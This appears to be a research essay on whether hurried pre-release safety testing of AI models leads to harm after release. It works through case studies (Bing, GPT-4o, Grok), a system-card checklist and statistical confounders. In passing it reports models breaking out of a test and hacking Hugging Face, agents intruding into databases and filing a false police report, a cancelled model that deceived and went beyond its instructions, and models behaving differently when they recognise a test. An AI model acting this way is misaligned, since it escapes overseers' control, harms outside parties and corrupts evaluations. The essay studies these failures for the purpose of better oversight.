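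The models under test are also improving, which adds to the slow work. METR's 38 hard tasks could not establish an upper limit for Mythos 5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) says that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. As old tests stop being informative, evaluators must spend more time designing new ones. AI can help write these too, but someone still has to check whether they measure the right thing.

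AI reviewers also make mistakes. An AI agent's search missed the January incident, although a person in a hurry might have overlooked the same files. A reviewer from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots. Evaluators can check for this by planting known examples of bad behaviour among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewer catches.

AI assistance probably lets testers do much more in a week when they are repeating runs or reading transcripts. It probably helps less with designing new tests, and hardly at all when a fix arrives the day before launch. A developer that cites AI assistance to justify a shorter testing window should be able to show that it finished the slow tests too.

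### A checklist for one system card

Few system cards will answer all of these questions, and a missing answer is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that the test was bad. The first two questions matter most because if outsiders tested a different model, or the safeguards changed afterwards, good answers to the rest may not apply to what the public is using.

1. Did each evaluator test the version that the developer released? If not, did the developer run the same tests on both versions and publish the comparison?
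2. Did the safeguards change after the last outside test, and did anyone outside the company test the change?
3. How many working days and people did each evaluator have, and how many runs could it make at once?
4. Which planned tests did the evaluators drop or leave unfinished? Trials with people and newly designed tests are the likeliest to be missing.
5. Where the card relies on an older model's results, is there evidence that the new model is no more capable in that field?
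6. Had the scores stopped rising when the testers stopped working on elicitation?
7. How many questions did the model refuse, and how did the developer score the refusals?
8. For each behaviour that the testers never saw, how many tries did they make, and with how many different prompts? Three divided by the number of tries gives the most favourable upper limit on its frequency. Three divided by the number of prompts gives a more cautious one.
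9. Who or what read the transcripts, what share did they read, and how many planted examples did they catch?
10. How often did the model show signs of recognising a test, and did it behave differently when it did?
11. What limits do the evaluators state in their own words, and could the developer edit those words? A later launch would ease a shortage of time, but not a lack of access or a poor method.
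12. What result would have delayed the release?

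## Counting harms after release and tracing them to testing

No regulator records harms from AI models the way the FDA does for drugs, so a researcher has to decide which events count, then search for them in company announcements, court filings and news reports.

### Events worth counting

| Event | Closest match for a drug | What should count |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Safety withdrawal | The developer removes a model because of a danger |
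| Rollback | Recall of a faulty batch | The developer restores an earlier version because the new one behaves badly |
| New restriction | Narrower approved use | The developer limits users, uses or features in a way it had not planned at launch |
| Raised risk rating | New boxed warning | The developer or an outside tester moves the same version to a higher danger level |
| Corrected system card | Corrected label | The developer changes a published safety result |
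| Documented injury | Confirmed side effect | Independent evidence links a particular injury to the model's output |

Post-release safety actions are corrective steps such as withdrawals, rollbacks, new restrictions and new warnings. Their dates are the easiest to find because the developer usually announces them, but the reason for each change needs checking. In July 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers because a cheaper model did much the same work, so that removal was not a safety action.

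Some safety actions apply to a whole product rather than to one model. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, which then added parental controls to ChatGPT, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Because the controls apply to the whole service, they resemble the warnings that the FDA gave to several antidepressants on one day. Counting them against every model in the service would record one decision as several events.

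The number of safety actions also depends on how closely a developer monitors its models. Developers that monitor closely find and fix more faults, so a study that counted only safety actions could rank a company that never looks for faults as the safest. Injury counts are less affected by this problem, but the causes of injuries are much harder to prove.

A count of harms should not include corrected system cards. A correction such as the one to Astra's health scores is evidence about the quality of the testing, whether or not anyone was hurt.

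### Gaps in the record

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public list, draws mostly on news stories, so it misses most incidents that no journalist hears about. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know about an incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff learned that their own models had broken out during one test only when Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. Downloaded models are even harder to track, because the developer has no record of what people do with them.

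Raw counts also don't account for how many people use each model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in April 2025. Suppose that a service of that size has ten known injuries in 50 weeks, and that a rival with two million weekly users has one known injury in ten weeks. The large service has 0.4 known injuries per billion user-weeks, and the small one has 50, a rate 125 times as high.

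Individual deaths are also hard to interpret when a chatbot has so many users. About nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group of 500 million would have about 45,000 suicides a year even if none of them had ever used a chatbot, so a death among ChatGPT's users is not in itself evidence against ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by one per cent, it would cause 450 more deaths a year, far more than the lawsuits describe, and the increase would barely be visible in national statistics.

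Harm also takes time to surface. Adam Raine died 333 days after the launch of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and his family sued 137 days later. A study that followed each model for a year would have missed the lawsuit. Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has been public for less than a month. A fair comparison would need the same follow-up period for both models, so a researcher would have to wait or ignore most of what people know about GPT-4o.

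Lawsuits tend to target well-known companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states and several private plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. The states coordinated their suits, shared lawyers and used long identical passages, many of which echoed earlier claims against Meta. Lawyers had a method that had worked once and a well-known company to try it on, so the 13 complaints aren't evidence of 13 separate failures, or that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than those of companies nobody has sued.

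Court filings contain details that no press release would, but each side picks its evidence. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the Raine family quoted selected parts of the chats. OpenAI itself filed the transcripts under seal, although the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

### Four questions for each case

When a hurried release ends in harm, it is tempting to blame the hurry. That is right only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

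1. Was the danger present in the version that the developer released?
2. Could a test that people knew about at the time have found it?
3. Did the developer skip or shorten that test for lack of time?
4. Would the result have changed the decision to release?

The first question matters because developers keep changing a model, and the instructions it runs on, after launch. The second matters because almost any fault looks easy to find in hindsight. The third is usually the hardest for outsiders to answer. A developer may leave out a test because nobody thought of it, because it costs too much or because managers don't care about the result, and extra days would not solve any of these problems.

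Many answers will be "unknown", and a researcher should leave them that way. An explanation can be unlikely as a whole even when each step sounds convincing. If each of the four answers has a 70% chance of being yes when all the earlier ones are yes, the chance that all four are yes is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%.

### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days it had produced threats against some users and a declaration of love to a New York Times columnist. Microsoft blamed long conversations, and on 17 February it limited each one to five questions.

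The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had adapted for search. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, so the underlying model had been in testing for months. The fault was there at release, and a tester could have found it by chatting for an afternoon. A simple cap did much to contain it, so Microsoft would probably have added one before launch if it had known how bad the problem was.

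Nothing public shows that Microsoft dropped such a test for lack of time. The company said it had not fully expected people to use a search tool for entertainment. Bing is evidence against the view that months of testing keep a product safe, because the months were spent testing a model and the problems came from how people used the product. The case isn't clear-cut, though, because outsiders don't know how long Microsoft tested its own version, and Google had announced a rival chatbot the day before the launch.

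### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risk into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

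A member of the testing team gave the Post a milder account, saying that one week was enough to finish the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. The team had rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

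The fallback plan is good evidence on the fourth question because it let test results change the launch without moving its date. It also made finding a problem less disruptive. Even so, the advisory board that reviews such results was warned that it would have little time to analyse them. The drug researchers suspected the same kind of hurried debate at the FDA.

OpenAI is known to have rushed GPT-4o's tests for events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Nobody has publicly traced such an event to the model. Staff expected it to pass the tests, and so far they appear to have been right.

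The *First Amended Complaint* in the Raine family's lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT gave Adam Raine information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. It blames a hurried launch, alleging that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch up to beat a Google event by one day and overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, which means searching for ways a model can do harm.

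The complaint's account of the one-week test repeats the Post's account, including its quotations, so it is not independent evidence. The complaint's claims about Google's event and the overruled staff go beyond the Post's reporting. OpenAI's internal messages should be able to confirm or refute those claims.

The record is mixed on the first question, whether the danger was there at release. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced its older rules for ChatGPT with the Model Spec. The new rules called for support and crisis resources in conversations about mental health, and told the model not to "change or quit the conversation". The family argues that this kept Adam talking when the safest response was to stop. However, some of what they object to came later. In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading about taking extra care. The model also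 changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year.

Testing in long conversations, a known method, could probably have found at least part of the problem. After Bing, developers had reason to know that a chatbot's safeguards could fail in such conversations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used conversations with several exchanges. The two figures are not a fair comparison, because OpenAI designed the later set of conversations to be harder and expected lower scores on it. OpenAI also published that comparison in August 2025, after the updates, so the 73.5% may not describe the model of May 2024.

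OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes four rounds of red-teaming by more than 100 outsiders and lists self-harm among the subjects. Three of the rounds included longer conversations, although the complaint comes close to suggesting that OpenAI tested the model only with single questions. The work ran from early March to late June, well past the May launch. But it concentrated on the new voice features, some of which OpenAI held back, so it may reveal little about how the model responds to a teenager typing for hours.

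The Post's sources don't say that OpenAI skipped a test of long conversations about suicide because it ran out of time. The family argues that the rush left OpenAI too little time to write coherent rules, so the Model Spec required ChatGPT both to refuse requests about self-harm and to assume that users meant well. This is possible, but when OpenAI revised the rules nine months later, with no May deadline to meet, it moved further in the direction the family objects to. The family also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI weakened the safeguards deliberately, to keep people using ChatGPT. If that is true, OpenAI had already decided to take the risk, and another month of testing might have clarified that risk without changing the decision.

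OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI said in its answer to the court that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. These points would matter to a jury, but they don't show whether the safeguards worked, because a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. In an August 2025 post quoted in the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

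The Raine case was still open in late 2026. In February a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among those it coordinates. By August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' legal team, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still treated OpenAI's liability as an open question.

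A verdict might not answer the question about deadlines. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs all claim that GPT-4o is a defective product, and a court could agree without deciding why OpenAI failed to find the defect. Researchers may learn more from the exchange of evidence before trial, which could reveal test plans and launch schedules that OpenAI has kept private. Fortune (2025) reported that seven other suits, filed in November 2025, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic (too eager to please). If those warnings exist in writing, their dates would show whether anyone asked for more time.

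### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to the same model within days because the new version flattered users. The update reached everyone on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI found that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

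OpenAI says it had combined several changes that each looked helpful. One of them rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

Before launch, the new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none of them had been assigned to look for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

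The danger was present at release, and a known test could have found it. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had published ways to measure flattery in language models, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", but its launch process included no such test. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a shortage of time. According to that account, the test was missing before anyone set the release date, and the testers' warning came early enough to act on.

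OpenAI may have been short of time even though it didn't say so, since a company might rather admit to a mistake of judgement than to haste. Making five major updates in a year also leaves little time to reconsider each one. Still, this is the best-documented case of harm reaching the public after a failed safety check, and the documents contain no evidence that a deadline contributed. Running the same tests for another two weeks would have produced more good scores and positive reactions from users.

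It is harder to say whether a bad score would have changed the decision. OpenAI had overruled its testers, but they had given it only an impression, and it might have taken a number more seriously. The company has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good. It has also proposed an extra trial phase in which volunteers use a model before release, which would take time.

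### A test written after the launch

OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 without a test for emotional reliance or for its handling of mental-health emergencies. OpenAI later wrote both tests and ran them on the August model, which gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental-health cases. The 3 October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI cautions that these rates don't reflect ordinary use.

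This answers the first question better than any lawsuit can, because it tests the version that people were using. Other developers could do the same with every model they have kept. It would take few resources and show how often developers released models with faults that a later test detects.

GPT-5 is weaker evidence about deadlines. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o described testers who seemed to be growing attached to the model (one remarked that it was their last day together) and called for research over longer periods. In May 2025 the company said it was studying emotional reliance but had not made this part of its launch process. So it had known of the risk for a year when GPT-5 came out. A two-week delay might have let OpenAI finish a nearly complete test, but if the work had been understaffed or given low priority for that year, two weeks could not have made up for it.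 Nobody outside OpenAI knows how close the test was to being ready.

By the time of GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI had added automated tests that simulate conversations of several exchanges about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Live trials showed no increase in bad responses about self-harm, but this did not fully match OpenAI's other test results. OpenAI had run the right kind of test in time, but it released the model without resolving the discrepancy and said it would look into it after launch. More time might have resolved it, although live use may be the only way to find out which result was right.

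### Grok, July 2025 and January 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler and other antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised four days later. It traced the posts to an update that changed the software around the model but not the model itself. The update was active for 16 hours and made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

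On xAI's account, no evaluation before the model's release could have caught the fault, because a later update introduced it. Testing the update would have meant showing Grok a few hundred hateful posts and reading its replies, which would have taken a few hours. xAI removed the faulty instructions quickly once Grok's posts drew attention, so a bad test result would probably have stopped the update. xAI didn't explain why nobody had run the test. It launched a new model, Grok 4, the next day, so its staff may well have been busy, but that is a guess.

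Six months later X restricted Grok's image editing because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. A tester could have found this danger in a minute by typing a single request, so lack of time is a poor explanation for missing it. A company that wanted to prevent such pictures would probably have expected these requests even without a test.

### Lawsuits and runaway agents in 2026

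On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families have filed seven suits against OpenAI. The families say the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. If so, the failure was in a decision about when to call the police, made long after any pre-release test. They also say ChatGPT was defective because it failed to challenge the shooter. A developer can test for that, but as reported, the families don't attribute either failure to a shortage of testing time.

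OpenAI disputes responsibility for another shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The case doesn't show harm from short testing, for the same reason that Tumbler Ridge doesn't, because a court would have to decide what a chatbot's owner owes to strangers, and the length of an evaluation has little bearing on that.

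According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing, and they cite whistleblowers and other internal critics. The accusation bears on the third question, but only in general terms. To trace a particular injury to a particular deadline, the states would have to name a test and show that OpenAI planned it and that the launch date cut it short.

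Four advocacy groups sued five developers in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to the complaint, the number of incidents under investigation grew from dozens to thousands. At least some of the incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, happened in the developers' own tests, so they don't belong in a count of harms after release. The increase may also be due as much to companies searching their records as to agents behaving worse.

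### Quick releases and missing stories

The public evidence does not support a yes to all four questions in any of these cases. GPT-4o's launch comes closest, but the evidence does not connect the tests that OpenAI reportedly hurried to the danger that the family describes.

Some quick releases led to no serious harm that outsiders know of. METR had a week or less with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, and no well-known injury or safety withdrawal followed either release. These cases offer limited reassurance. GPT-4.5 was expensive and stayed in wide use for only a few months, and METR's time was only one part of the testing. Serious harm may also be rare whatever a developer does. If one release in 20 led to it, ten releases in a row would pass without any about 60% of the time.

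Cases like these can show how a failure happens. OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update shows that good scores and positive user feedback can outweigh the unease of experienced testers. A developer can act on that without knowing how common it is. A single well-documented launch, with a dated test plan and a test removed from it, would likewise show how a deadline can weaken testing.

Cases chosen because something went wrong cannot show how often haste leads to harm. If two of 40 hurried releases and two of 40 unhurried ones had serious failures, the failure rate would be 5% in both groups. Someone who collected only stories of hurried releases that went wrong would still find two. To find the rate, a researcher would have to list every release in a period, including those where nothing went wrong, and record how long the testing took before looking up what happened next.

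## Separating haste from other causes

A researcher can reach the wrong answer even with a complete list of releases. In a hypothetical example, a researcher records 80 releases, 40 with long safety testing and 40 with short, and counts how many caused harm.

| | Long testing: releases that caused harm | Short testing: releases that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Large upgrades | 15 of 30 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
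| Small updates | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All releases | 16 of 40 (40%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |

Among both large upgrades and small updates, releases with short testing caused harm more often than those with long testing. They appear safer when the two groups are combined because three-quarters of them were small updates, while three-quarters of the long-tested releases were large upgrades, which often cause harm however long the testing lasts.

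Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. One can correct for it by estimating the harm rate if all 80 releases had received the same testing. Half are large upgrades and half are small, so short testing for all would give a harm rate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. Long testing for all would give 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. Short testing therefore adds 15 percentage points, even though the overall harm rate was 7.5 points lower for releases with short testing. The correction works only if nothing besides the size of the upgrade affects both testing time and harm.

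Full reversals are uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites simulations in which they occurred no more than about 3% of the time. But those simulations filled their tables at random, which is not how developers choose testing times. A confounder can also hide half of an effect without reversing it, which is harder to notice. And with only 80 releases, chance alone would produce a gap as large as this one about one time in five, even if testing time made no difference.

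### Seven confounders

| Confounder | How it can mislead | Short testing probably looks |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | Bigger upgrades get longer tests and can do more damage | Safer than it is |
| Suspected danger | Developers extend testing when early results worry them | Safer than it is |
| Openness | Developers that give outsiders more time may also disclose more faults | Safer than it is |
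| Safety culture | Careful developers test for longer and also build better safeguards | Worse than it is |
| Number of users | Riskier models may get long tests and a small first audience | Worse than it is |
| Type of product | Chatbots and hacking agents need different tests and cause different harms | Either |
| Later updates | Harm may come from a version that did not exist at launch | Closer to harmless, since the harm has little to do with the original tests |

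These directions are guesses about what usually happens. A race could reverse the direction for capability if developers hurried their biggest upgrades most, while better practice could strengthen it. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and deeper access for significant jumps in capability. If developers followed that advice, they would evaluate the most dangerous models most thoroughly.

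Suspected danger is probably the hardest confounder to remove. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its testing of GPT-6 Astra and slowed the model's development because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If Astra later caused serious harm, it would count as a failure of long testing in a simple comparison.

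Doctors face the same problem, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication, when they give a treatment mainly to their sickest patients. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, simulated a treatment that cut the odds of death by 40%. When sicker patients were about twice as likely as healthier ones to receive it, the treatment appeared to have no effect. When they were more than five times as likely, it appeared to raise the odds of death by 60%.

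Adjusting for patients' severity of illness helped only if severity was measured well. Sjoding and colleagues tried a severity score that, 70% of the time, ranked a patient who died above one who survived. With strong confounding and 1,000 patients, nearly 90% of the simulated studies wrongly found a harmless treatment harmful. With 10,000 patients, all of them did, because the extra data made the wrong answer look more certain.

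Nobody has a comparable danger score for AI models. The nearest substitute would be a developer's own written estimate of the danger, dated before it decided how long to test. A standard for drug research, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, notes that epidemiologists have called this bias "intractable", partly because the expectation that guides a treatment exists only in one doctor's mind. AI safety staff tend to write memos, so their expectations may be on record.

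A developer can also limit the number of early users because it suspects a model is dangerous. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released Astra only to businesses, so that they could fix their own security weaknesses. Having fewer early users leads to fewer early injuries, whatever the tests found. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of competing developers, raising a company's market share from 10% to 40% doubles the part of its incident risk that depends on market share. The simulation assumes this relationship, and nobody has measured the real one.

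Measuring safety culture is difficult too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' written policies, and gives one developer 10% on having outsiders replicate its evaluations. Such scores measure promises, which a company can change, so any score for culture needs a date. Axios noted in August that Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough to carry on.

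A developer's openness affects how many harms are recorded more than how many occur. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the key limitations of research based on public incidents. Openness also affects which testing windows outsiders know about, so a secretive developer may be missing from both the incident data and the data on testing windows.

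Later updates can change how people use a model even when the model stays the same. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. If dots cause harm, researchers who date everything from Astra's launch will attribute the harm to the testing before launch, regardless of how OpenAI tested the agents.

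### Adjusting for too much

Adjusting for every recorded difference between releases would be a mistake, because some of those differences result from the testing. Suppose a long evaluation finds a danger and the developer adds a safeguard that prevents harm. A researcher who compares only models with equally strong safeguards would miss this benefit of the longer test and conclude that testing time doesn't matter.

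The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the contraceptive pill. The pill can cause blood clots through its chemistry, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A researcher measuring the pill's overall effect on clotting should therefore not compare only women who are pregnant, or only women who aren't. The researcher has to know what caused what to decide which factors to adjust for, because a common cause and an intermediate step can produce identical data.

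For AI models, the order of decisions would often show whether a safeguard resulted from testing or is a confounder. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the public version uses tools, which takes significant computing power. If a test result prompted this monitoring, it is part of what testing achieved, and the study should not adjust for it. If OpenAI would have done it anyway, it is a confounder.

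A list of releases also leaves out models that developers cancelled because of test results. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped it after it did poorly in alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, citing the Wall Street Journal). The model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond its instructions. OpenAI was releasing models very quickly at the time. GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna had all come out that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

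A study of released models would omit GPT-6.1 Astra, even though stopping a dangerous model is the most useful thing a test can do. A better study would count planned releases and record a cancelled model as having caused no harm to the public. Outsiders usually learn of a cancelled model only from a leak or an announcement, so developers would have to register their plans confidentially.

### Five ways to make the comparison

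A researcher could follow one developer over time, which removes fixed differences between companies. This works only if nothing else that affects harm changed along with the testing time. City AM's contrast between six months for GPT-4 and a few days for later models badly fails this condition, because OpenAI's models, products and number of users all changed in between. Comparing consecutive releases helps, but even a few months can bring a large jump in capability.

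Comparing releases just before and just after a rival's launch keeps the dates closer together. This method assumes that the two sets of models would have been equally safe without the rival. It fails if developers bring forward the models that are nearly ready and hold back the troublesome ones. It also fails if developers were already hurrying because of a rumour, since the "before" releases were then rushed too. Launches also cluster, so one release can be "before" one rival's launch and "after" another's. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates in the same week as Astra.

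Unexpected launches avoid the problem of rumours, because a developer can't prepare for a competitor's launch it doesn't foresee. Economists would use the surprise as an instrument, meaning an outside event that changes testing time for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is. Suppose that releases affected by a surprise lose four working days of testing and have a harm rate two percentage points higher than other releases. Dividing two by four gives an estimated increase in the harm rate of half a percentage point per lost day.

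The estimate is right only if the surprise affects harm through testing time alone, and the surprise probably has other effects. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and the company moved resources away from planned products. A developer in that position might also weaken a safeguard that annoys users. Dividing the added harm by the lost days would then attribute all of it to shorter tests. If surprises shorten testing by only half a day on average, the division would also double any such error.

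Governments have also changed release dates. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 at the US government's request, and the public launch followed on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The 13-day delay did not come from OpenAI's own schedule, but the government reportedly made the request because of concerns about hacking (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*), so suspected danger again affects both the delay and any later harm.

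New rules could provide a better comparison if they took effect for different developers at different times. Suppose the harm rate falls from 10% to 6% among developers covered by a testing rule, and from 9% to 8% among those not yet covered. The rule's estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, a fall of three percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The assumption fails if lawmakers start with the developers whose recent record was unusually bad, because those developers would probably have improved anyway.

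Comparing countries with different rules is also difficult because developers usually release one model worldwide. If a European rule lengthens testing of that model, no unaffected group remains for comparison. If a developer delays only the European launch, millions of people elsewhere will already have used the model, and any improvement may come from that experience. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed releases. Its data covered only the first ten months of the rules for general-purpose models, before the EU could enforce them, so researchers have had little variation caused by these rules to study.

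Random assignment is the only one of the five methods that removes the confounders by design. An organiser gives several teams the same model and randomly assigns each team either one week or four to test it. Capability, users and safety culture cannot explain a difference in what the teams find, because every team has the same model from the same developer. The method assumes that the teams don't share results and that those with a week work as they would before a real launch. A shared connection with a usage cap, which Axios reported as common, could spoil the experiment because one team's tests could slow another's. Even a perfect experiment would measure only whether hurried testing misses more dangers, not whether competition causes the hurry or whether the missed dangers hurt anyone.

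### Too few releases

Suppose that 15% of hurried releases and 5% of unhurried ones lead to serious harm. A study has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the difference is real. The number of releases it needs in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

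where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two harm rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.01, or 137. A slightly more exact version gives about 140, so the study needs about 280 releases in total.

Frontier developers don't release that many models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) collected benchmark scores for 34 frontier models from ten developers, released over the 22 months from June 2024 to March 2026. At that pace, 280 releases would take about 15 years, or about 22 years counting only the 23 models in the paper's core set, which leaves out variants of the same release. The paper doesn't cover every frontier model, and releases have since become more frequent, but even at twice the pace, 280 releases would take more than seven years. miclchen's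 list of testing windows has only 13 entries.

With 17 releases in each group, a study would have at best about a one-in-six chance of detecting a difference between a 15% harm rate after hurried testing and a 5% rate after unhurried testing. For an 80% chance, the rate after hurried testing would have to exceed 40%. A finding of "no significant difference" from today's data would be almost no evidence that hurried testing is harmless. Even the 2008 drug study, which had 313 drugs, did not settle the question.

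Finer measures of outcomes reduce the number of releases needed. A researcher could run the same safety tests on every released model and record the share it fails, instead of recording harm as yes or no. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would then take 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or about 63 releases per group. That is less than half as many, but still nearly seven years' worth at the earlier pace. These scores don't depend on how many people use the model or whether the developer admits its faults. But they don't measure harm itself, because a model can fail many tests and never hurt anyone.

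Pooling smaller updates with major releases would add cases quickly, but updates to the same model are not independent. If each model has five versions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, then 300 versions carry about as much information as 100 independent releases. Small updates are also less likely to cause serious harm. If the rate of serious harm falls from 15% to 3% for hurried releases and from 5% to 1% for the others, hurried releases are still three times as risky, but the study needs about 760 releases in each group. Pooling therefore works better when the outcome is a test score than when it is a rare injury.

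### The closest existing study

Nobody appears to have published a study linking the time spent testing AI models to harm after release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists reduced evaluation as a possible effect of competition, but says such effects "need to be established within the setting being assessed".

The closest evidence comes from a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired up 338 participants as rival developers. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the participant's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

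The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose unsafe development about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Participants who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but one version of this analysis gave a p-value of 0.048 and another gave 0.113, so the finding in the paper's title is less certain than the title implies.

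The game provides little evidence about release deadlines. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself makes people less careful. Nobody ran a safety test, and an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. The effect of a rival's last move still merits study because it suggests that one hurried release could lead to another.

### A study that could start now

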